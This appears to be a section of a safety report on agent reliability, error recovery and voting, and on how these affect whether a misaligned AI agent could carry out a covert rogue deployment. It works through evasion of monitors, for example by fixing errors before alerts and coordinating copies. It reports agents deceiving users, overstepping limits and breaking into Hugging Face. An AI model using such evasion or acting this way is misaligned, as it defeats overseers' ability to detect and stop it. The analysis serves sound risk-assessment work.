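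### How small gains per step lengthen a chain

Progress on short tests can look slow just when it matters most for long attempts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If p is the success rate per step and s is the chance of finishing the whole chain, the longest chain an agent can manage is

H = ln s / ln p

Solving the earlier formula P = p^n for n gives the number of steps an agent can complete with a given chance of finishing. At an even chance, raising the accuracy of each step, p, from 90 to 91 percent increases that number from 6.6 to 7.3. Raising p from 98 to 99 percent increases it from 34 to 69, and at 99.9 percent it reaches 693. Near 100 percent, the number of steps gained per point of accuracy grows roughly as 1/(1 − p)². A rise from 99 to 99.9 percent would be barely visible on a test of single steps.

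The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Small models were almost perfect on a single turn, so a one-step test showed almost no advantage for larger models, but the larger models kept the total right for many more turns.

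Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because long conversations are harder for models to process and partly because earlier errors led to new ones. The researchers edited the record of a model's earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers, then measured its accuracy at a later turn. The model made more new errors when the record contained more wrong answers. This effect, which they called self-conditioning, also occurred in larger models. Models that reason in writing before answering largely avoided it and completed much longer chains of steps. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than a thousand steps in a single turn.

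Self-conditioning matters if the agent can continue after most errors, but not if the first error ends the attempt. The agent that makes an error on 1 percent of its actions, with one error in ten ending the attempt, finishes a hundred actions about 90 percent of the time. If its error rate rose to 5 percent after the first mistake, it would finish about 80 percent of the time. It could avoid some of that decline by restarting without the record of its mistakes, but it would also lose whatever it had learned about the company's systems.

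Self-conditioning should make the hazard rate rise during a task, while Hamilton's fit shows it falling. Both results can be right, because METR's agents reason before they act and can test their work, and the falling average may come from the mixture of easy and hard tasks.

A single early error can still damage much of a strong model's later work. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in an argument that other work depended on, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

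### Getting the same result twice

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that reliability lags behind capability. It uses four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes with small changes and faults (robustness), whether it can predict when it is likely to fail (predictability), and how bad its failures are (safety).

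The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including changing bookings and paying refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times.

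Overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks may give agents more ways to fail, though they do not rule out other explanations.

Consistency was low across all the models. One sign is the gap between two scores, pass@k and pass^k. The first counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second only if all k succeed. An agent with an 80 percent chance on every task would score over 99.9 percent on pass@5 and 33 percent on pass^5, while an agent that always solved the same 80 percent of tasks and failed the rest would score 80 percent on both. Pass@k is more relevant to a misaligned agent that can retry without being noticed, and something like pass^k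 is more relevant if one failure ends the attempt.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. But their measure of consistent outcomes also gives full marks for consistent failure. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task, its score for the task is

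C = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A small model that fails all five runs scores 1, while a larger one that succeeds in three of them scores 0.04. The larger model is less consistent but more dangerous, since it sometimes gets past an obstacle that always stops the smaller one. Consistency could therefore fall and then rise as models go from never solving a task to always solving it. A success rate of 99 percent would give a score of 0.96, so the low scores of the newest models show that they were still far from that level on many tasks.

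Agents also varied in how they went about a task. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing power was hard to predict, especially on GAIA. This variation would make it harder for investigators who had studied one attempt by a misaligned agent to recognise the next, but an unusual burst of activity might draw attention to it. On hard tasks, Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions, and each extra action in a monitored system is another chance of being detected.

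#### Which parts improved

Most models already coped well when the researchers made tools fail 20 percent of the time or changed the format of the data that agents received. They had more trouble when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, though the newest models did modestly better. A misaligned agent writes its own plan, so sensitivity to wording may hinder it less than an unfamiliar system would.

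Predictability improved only in part. After each task, the researchers asked agents how confident they were that they had succeeded. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their average success rate. However, an agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and reports 70 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports don't distinguish successes from failures. The ability to make that distinction, called discrimination, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

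A misaligned agent needs discrimination more than calibration. Calibration helps it decide whether an attempt is worth making, but it needs discrimination to choose a safe route through a company's defences. The agent also has to judge each obstacle before acting, which is probably harder than judging a finished task.

The safety results improved most clearly. On τ-bench, an AI model checked the agents' actions for unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, failure to verify a customer's identity and giving in to attempts to get around company policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common fault. An agent that breaks fewer rules by accident gives people fewer reasons to examine its work, so this progress could make a misaligned agent harder to notice.

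These tests cannot show how close any model is to 99 percent reliability. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 τ-bench tasks five times each, so an agent that failed 1 percent of the time would fail about once. They also used only one set of agent software per benchmark, and other software might give different results.

### Whether errors on long tasks are random

Two agents with the same failure rate can fail in very different ways. One might make the same mistake every time, and the other a different mistake on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by giving models the same task many times. They split the error into bias, which is the part that stays the same across runs, and variance, which is the part that changes:

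incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Incoherence ranges from 0, when all of a model's error is systematic, as it would be if the model steadily pursued the wrong goal, to 1, when all of it is random. In every task and leading model tested, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were no more coherent, and sometimes less.

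Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

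Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent, although the total error drops by four fifths. The result therefore means that the remaining errors on long tasks are increasingly random, and that larger models may not get rid of them. It doesn't mean that capable models make random errors more often.

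Random errors would hurt a misaligned agent whose plan needs a hundred actions toward the same goal, because it might lose track of the plan even if nobody stopped it. If nobody noticed the failure, however, the agent could try again, and it would then benefit from getting different results on each attempt. This variation would also help many copies working separately on one obstacle. Voting among several answers can also reduce random errors.

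The tests used ordinary questions and programming tasks, and measured error against the intended answer. They did not involve an agent known to have a harmful aim of its own. Such an agent could pursue its aim consistently while using erratic methods, and the measure of incoherence would not distinguish this from having an inconsistent aim.

### Work that no program can mark

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when nobody can say for months whether a decision was right, or when people disagree about what a good result looks like. This is one likely reason models' reliability has improved unevenly.

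METR's November update included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

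Hong (2026) found a similar weakness when six models were given real tasks from Epoch AI's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

A misaligned agent would need to make several judgments on which it gets little feedback. It gets an error message when it mistypes a command, but no such signal when an engineer finds its behaviour odd. It might learn that it chose the wrong day or the wrong cloud provider only when the company shut it down. Models may therefore improve much faster at writing the code for an attempt than at choosing when and how to make it. They would also improve quickly at anything they can practise and check in private, such as getting past a copy of a security system.

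### Success rates inside OpenAI

Benchmarks use tidy tasks, so the results that companies report from their own work are a useful comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of the table. The horizons below them come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, treating all tasks in each group as the same length, near the middle of the group's range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

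| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50 percent horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80 percent horizon grew by less than a third. We would expect this if reliability lagged behind capability, but the calculation is sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32 percent instead of 35, the implied 80 percent horizon would have been 28 minutes.

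Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The agent in the invented example would need some skill at writing such code to start its copy on outside machines, although running a single copy takes less skill than running a service with millions of users.

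A misaligned agent could not ask for help with a secret attempt, so success without intervention is the more relevant measure. In an earlier OpenAI report covering the previous six months, more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Rundown AI pointed out that the report's success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If many of those tasks failed, the true success rate was lower.

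#### Naam's comparison with forecasts

Naam argues that results like these contradict the best-known forecasts of AI progress. Naam used Epoch AI's capability index to estimate recent models' METR horizons and compared them with internal horizons calculated from the companies' own data. For models of matching capability, the estimated 80 percent METR horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one, as mentioned earlier, and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the index gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

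The 12-minute figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's published success rates. The 26.7-hour figure looks less secure. A 50 percent horizon of a working week, as of November, would imply an 80 percent horizon of about eight hours if the gap between the two were fivefold. Using eight hours instead of 26.7 would reduce the ratio to the 12-minute figure from 133 to about 40, which is still very large.

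The mix of tasks may explain part of it. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The success rate on delegated tasks understates the improvement in agents if people hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstates it if people learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those. For example, suppose that monitoring made up a quarter of the tasks and code for running models made up the rest. At the success rates given above for these two kinds of work, the average would be about 39 percent. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, the average would rise to 52 percent with no change in the agents.

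Naam also lists the critique that some delegated tasks are impossible. Someone may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to confirm an idea that turns out to be wrong. METR designs its tasks to be solvable, but nobody does this for everyday work. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents could never succeed on more than 80 percent of them, however short they were. Correcting the October figures for this would raise the implied 80 percent horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 minutes. If half were impossible, the corrected horizon would be about four and a half hours. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the difference only if they were very common, and they cannot have been that common in monitoring, where agents succeeded 79 percent of the time.

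The remaining difference is probably a real one between tidy and untidy work. An attack on a company would be like everyday work in some ways, since the agent would have to deal with undocumented systems, missing permissions and people who do unexpected things. It might be easier in other ways, because the agent could choose its own target, drop a plan that looked impossible and check for itself whether a file had arrived. OpenAI's agents had to do the tasks they were given, to someone else's satisfaction.

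### Which parts of reliability need separate work

As models have become more capable, they have become more successful at tasks with checkable results, better calibrated and more obedient to explicit rules, though Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have deliberately trained for calibration and obedience. Consistency, discrimination and judgment without quick feedback have improved less. More capable models may still get better at these, but the past two years give little reason to expect them to improve as fast as METR's time horizons have grown.

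In *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) argued that benchmarks measure average performance, while driving and surgery require good performance in the worst case. The post estimated that each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, usually takes another round of engineering. It also estimated that human drivers make about one fatal error in ten billion decisions, assuming 100 decisions per mile. A commenter objected that drivers can correct most wrong decisions before they do any harm, so the figure reflects these corrections and roads that leave room for error as well as careful driving.

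Developers have commercial reasons to do this engineering. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. A company that wants to sell agents for unattended work therefore has to make them more consistent and better at recognising their own failures. If one of those agents were misaligned, it would have the same abilities when it tried to cause a catastrophe.

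Developers have no such reason to teach agents to go unnoticed, but they might do it by accident. If a company penalises a model in training whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. In both cases the company would record fewer flags, which would look like progress.

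## How agents notice and repair their own errors

An agent can get through a long attempt by repairing its errors, even if it doesn't make fewer of them. If it makes an error in 1 percent of its actions but repairs 90 percent of those errors in time, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent. This raises its chance of finishing a hundred actions from 37 to about 90 percent.

### The four stages of recovery

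Recovery has four stages: the agent makes an error, it notices the error, it still has time to undo the error, and its repair works. Let e be the error rate per step, a the chance that the agent notices an error, b the chance that it can still undo the error by then, and c the chance that the repair works. The rate of errors that remain is

e × (1 − a × b × c)

The chances that an agent notices an error, is in time to repair it, and repairs it successfully multiply, so its chance of recovery can't exceed the lowest of the three. Suppose an agent notices 99 percent of its errors, is in time to repair 60 percent of those, and succeeds in 99 percent of the repairs it attempts. It then recovers from 59 percent of its errors and finishes a hundred steps 66 percent of the time. Noticing every error would raise that 66 percent only to 67, while being in time for 80 percent of the errors it notices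 would raise it to 81.

To avoid being caught, the agent has to repair its error before the people or programs watching it notice. Suppose an error leaves a trace that disappears when the agent fixes it, and the repair takes ten minutes on average. If an engineer looks at that part of the system about once a day, the agent finishes first more than 99 percent of the time. If an automatic monitor reacts in one minute on average, the agent finishes first about 9 percent of the time. (Both figures assume that repair and detection times are random, with a constant chance of each happening in any given minute.) Many traces also remain after the repair, because logs record the correction along with the mistake.

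Developers can make more errors reversible. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves matching snapshots of an agent's records and its working environment. After a mistake, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try again, using information from the failed attempt. Agents completed more long engineering tasks with this system than with the alternatives the researchers tested. But the system can restore only an environment that it controls. A misaligned agent might restore its own files this way, but it could not make an engineer forget an alert.

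### How often agents recover from ordinary errors

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 records of agents browsing the web, editing documents and spreadsheets, and moving between applications. Two AI models marked the errors in each record, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 of them without help. They recovered from 55 percent of errors on desktop tasks and 33 percent on web tasks. The web tasks used a different model and different agent software, so the tasks themselves may not explain the gap.

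Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents usually noticed an error about one step after making it, but the time they took to repair it varied much more. The longest recovery took 78 steps. In 172 cases an agent got past an error without any sign that it had noticed, for example by eventually giving up a pointless loop between two web pages. These timings cover only the errors that agents recovered from, so we can't tell from them whether the other errors persisted because agents missed them or because the repairs failed.

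Newer models did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46 percent of its errors on desktop tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, from 66 percent. If an agent made errors on 1 percent of its steps and could survive them only by recovering, those rates would let it finish a hundred steps 58 and 71 percent of the time. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, later corrected only 19 percent of its faulty steps in two tests of tool use, and describes a training method meant to raise that share. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but none of these models came close to recovering from 90 percent of its errors.

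Fixing only some errors did not seem to help. Agents completed 60 percent of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, 21 percent of those on which they recovered from none, and 18 percent of those on which they recovered from some but not all. This would be expected if one uncorrected error is often enough to make a task fail. But the comparison probably understates the benefit of partial recovery a little, because an agent must make at least two errors to fix only some of them, and tasks with several errors are probably harder.

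After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76 percent of later errors of the same type, compared with 48 percent of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned the first time. Another possible reason is that the agents that recovered the first time could already handle that type of error.

### Whether a falling hazard rate is a sign of recovery

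The same problem affects a less direct kind of evidence. If agents' hazard rate, their chance of failing per minute, falls as a task goes on, they may be finding their early mistakes and learning how the task works. In the Weibull curve that persuaded Ord that hazard rates fall, the rate fell more steeply for people than for AI agents, which would be consistent with people being better at correcting themselves.

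But a falling average may only mean that the runs that survive longest are on easier tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1 percent chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50 percent chance. In the first hour, the average is about 25 percent. After ten hours, almost every run still going is on an easy task, so the average has dropped to about 1 percent even though no agent has recovered from an error.

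Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a time-horizon curve alone cannot rule out this explanation. It also cannot rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these possibilities. If the hazard rate is constant, completing a task twice in a row is as hard as completing one task that is twice as long. If the hazard rate falls with k = 0.6, it is as hard as completing one task that is 3.2 times as long, because the second run has to get through the early part again, where the hazard rate is highest. For a typical leading model in METR's data, completing a task twice was only as hard as completing one task about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Runs of the same task had the same outcome so often that differences between tasks could account for the whole decline in the hazard rate.

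Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. In METR's first set of results, the rate for the five leading models appeared not to fall, and may have risen. The larger, newer set was less clear. When Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times came from real attempts, he could not rule out a falling rate for any leading model. The analysis assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. The rate could also appear to rise because tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

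Other evidence suggests that k is a poor measure of recovery. k has hardly changed as models have improved, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from many more of its errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several points, and planting errors along the way. Researchers could then see whether an agent that survives longer repaired its mistakes or had an easier task.

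### Taking a vote

An agent that often fails to notice its own errors can still avoid many of them by working out each step several times and comparing the answers. The theory goes back to *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures by the mathematician John von Neumann (1952), published in 1956. He wanted to know how a machine could be more reliable than its parts. Without correction, small errors accumulate and eventually make a long calculation unreliable. A memory unit with a 1 percent chance of switching to the opposite value on each cycle holds the right value only 57 percent of the time after a hundred cycles.

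His remedy was to feed the same information to three identical machines and accept the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3η²(1 − η), and the chance that all three are wrong is η³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³

If an agent has a 1 percent error rate, the majority of three independent attempts will be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. Taking such a vote before each of a hundred actions would raise the agent's chance of getting them all right from about 37 percent to about 97 percent.

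The part that counts the votes can also fail. If it gives the wrong result 0.1 percent of the time, the combined error rate is about 0.13 percent, and more reliable voters can hardly lower it. If the counter fails more than one time in six, the result gets closer to a coin toss with each round of voting. Von Neumann noted that a machine of this design cannot be more reliable than its last part. He avoided this limit by carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines, so that no single part could decide the result. This is harder for an agent acting on the world, because one copy has to issue the command, however many copies agree on it.

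The calculation also assumes that the machines fail independently, and von Neumann acknowledged that dependent failures would be more realistic. A common-cause failure gives all three machines the same wrong answer, which then wins the vote. The table shows what happens when each machine still has a 1 percent error rate but all three share some of their errors.

| Share of each copy's errors that all three have in common | Error rate after the vote | Chance of a hundred correct steps |
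|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 97% |
| One tenth | 0.12% | 88% |
| Half | 0.51% | 60% |
| All | 1% | 37% |

Adding voters does not remove the errors that all the copies share. Five independent copies would bring the error rate down to about 0.001 percent, but if all the copies share a tenth of their errors, the rate stays above 0.1 percent however many vote. Copies of one AI model probably share many errors because they have the same weights. Different models would probably share fewer, but a misaligned agent might not find another model that would help it.

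### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to complete a very long chain of steps with a small model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Leading models had mostly failed to write out a whole solution with more than five or six discs.

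The researchers split the puzzle into single moves and gave each to a fresh copy of the model. Each copy received only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next copy. Long records tend to make models less accurate, and errors in them can lead to more errors. Starting afresh at each move removed both problems.

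For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, L is the required lead, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^L)

A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time would make about a thousand errors in a million moves. If its errors were independent, requiring a lead of three votes would reduce this to about one error in a billion moves, giving it a 99.9 percent chance of solving the whole puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which keeps the amount of computation manageable for very long chains. In the experiment, the system made all million moves correctly.

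The researchers also had to deal with errors that different copies shared. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because both were signs of confusion. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for shorter ones. If errors had been independent, the first two answers would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong far more often when the system tried to repair badly formatted answers, and discarding those answers removed some of these cases. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

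This worked because the researchers knew the steps in advance and a program could compare the answers at once. They supplied the strategy, so each move had one right answer, and the model needed only to apply the rule to the current position of the discs. The system also finished each vote before passing on the move, so wrong answers did no damage. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and they tested only the first. In early experiments they also had models split up a problem themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication also has one right answer that anyone can check.

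Voting among copies of an agent makes errors more likely when a wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If each copy has a 40 percent chance of being right and a 60 percent chance of giving the same wrong answer, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins only 23 percent of the time. A misaligned agent that asked its copies whether a security team would notice an action might therefore become confident in a wrong answer.

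Meyerson and colleagues see splitting work into very small steps as good for safety, because a copy that sees only one step has little room to pursue its own aim, and people can check and restrict each step separately. That argument is weaker if the system that splits up the work is misaligned, since the plan is then harmful even if each copy does its part honestly.

### Why agents in teams check less

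Voting requires several agents to do the same step. Companies more often give each agent a different part of a job, which can make errors less likely to be noticed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two goals.

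Programs built by teams of the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs built by a single agent. The difference was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they knew. An agent that saw a problem outside its own part often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

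Across all five models, the share of cases caught was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. When the researchers adjusted for whether anyone in a run had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points. This fits their explanation that responsibility became diffuse in teams, but does not prove it. The AI model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one.

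Most of the obvious remedies did not work reliably. These included having agents review each other's work, telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. A group chat helped the two strongest models somewhat. Putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification.

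The pattern was less clear on a second task, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse, but this time the difference was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. Testing, discovery and repair consistently explained part of the difference for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

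A group of misaligned agents could have similar trouble with errors that no single member is responsible for catching. If one copy decides when to move data and another decides where to send it, each choice may look harmless while the two together attract attention, and neither copy may think it should check the combination. The agents in these experiments had no secret aim, though, and they kept to their own tasks partly because developers train them to follow instructions closely. Copies that all cared about the same hidden result might check it more carefully. They could also put one copy in charge, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. That copy would have to read the others' work and send them corrections, which would give people monitoring the system more messages to find.

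### Recovery during a harmful attempt

Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks in which an agent can see that something has gone wrong, for example because a command or test fails or a web page looks different from what it expected. Many steps of a harmful attempt would give no such feedback, because people who become suspicious may not show it. If the agent notices only one in ten of these errors, it can recover from at most one in ten, however good it is at repairs.

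The agent also cannot rehearse these steps properly, because a private copy of a company's systems does not include the people who will be on duty or what they already suspect. A vote among copies of the agent cannot supply information that none of them has. Models get little practice at such judgments in training, and METR has found them weaker at strategic judgment than at programming.

An agent cannot undo an error once people have recognised it as a sign of harmful intent. Trying to repair the error may make recognition more likely, because the repair adds actions that someone might see. If each action carried a 0.5 percent risk of exposure, an agent that took two extra actions to fix each of ten errors would run about a 10 percent risk from those 20 actions alone. At the same rate, a single repair as long as the 78-step recovery that Duan and colleagues recorded would carry a 32 percent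 risk.

On the other hand, most of the preparation for a harmful attempt may be ordinary software work. In the invented example, the agent has to write scripts, split a large file into pieces, check that the pieces have arrived and get a model running on a new machine. Mistakes in these tasks are ordinary programming errors, so an agent that has become good at fixing its own code would be just as good at fixing them. It could also test much of the work in private before anyone could see it.

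How much this helps depends on the remaining steps. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of making an error on each of a hundred actions. On 90 of those actions it recovers from 90 percent of its errors, but on the other ten it cannot recover from any. It would still finish 83 percent of the time, not much less than the 90 percent it would achieve if it recovered equally well on all hundred. That supports the view that ordinary software skill contributes a lot to an agent's reliability.

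The agent probably also makes more errors on the ten steps without recovery, because it has had less practice at them. If its error rate on those steps were 5 percent, it would finish only 55 percent of the time. Perfect recovery on the other 90 steps would raise this to 60 percent. The agent would gain more by replacing five of the ten steps with ordinary software work, which would raise its chance of finishing to 70 percent. If the company's monitoring instead made 20 of the hundred steps impossible to recover from, the agent's chance would fall to 33 percent, even if its software skills stayed the same.

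## What happens after a failure is seen

Most of the calculations so far assume that one visible failure ends an attempt. This requires someone to notice the failure, recognize it as more than a bug, and act before the agent finishes. Their response must also cover every copy of the model that could continue the attempt and every later model that might try the same thing. If any of these steps fails, the agent may get another chance.

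The chance that an error ends the attempt is the product of the chances that each link holds. If each of the four links holds 90 percent of the time, 66 percent of errors end the attempt. If people recognise only 30 percent of the errors they notice as more than bugs, and the other links stay at 90 percent, that share falls to 22 percent. The agent with a 1 percent chance of error on each of a hundred actions would finish 37 percent of the time if every error were fatal, 52 percent of the time if 66 percent were, and 80 percent of the time if 22 percent were.

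These figures assume that the agent can repeat a step after an error that doesn't get it stopped, and that people don't become more watchful afterwards. But even an alarm that doesn't stop the agent may lead people to read the logs more closely.

### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR did the work for its Frontier Risk Report between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public report.

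METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. An agent needs those last three abilities most once people have noticed something, because it has to guess what they know and what they will check next.

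An active investigation begins only after someone has noticed a problem and taken it seriously. METR's conclusion is therefore reassuring about what a company could do once it was investigating, but it doesn't cover how long a small deployment might run before then.

METR also found that, on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

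METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could catch all 44 if companies applied it. But a case in which the agent erased the evidence would probably not be on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

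The companies had no right to veto the public report, but METR accepted other limits. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR disclosed this only when it thought the change was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. One reader of its newsletter commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and some of its decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

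METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December. In October its staff published the much narrower *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but did not remove anything. In the spring, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its finding that companies could shut one down may already be out of date.

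### How long people took to respond in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 were unplanned tests of how people respond when an AI agent oversteps its limits. The agents seem to have done so to complete tasks that people had set, not to pursue a lasting harmful aim. The incidents are therefore better evidence about people's responses than about how well a misaligned agent could hide.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

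In July, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that a team at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in late May, when an agent used an unauthorised message board and reached the internet without permission. The people who led the later security response did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

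On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed some of the holes it found, and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed. By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

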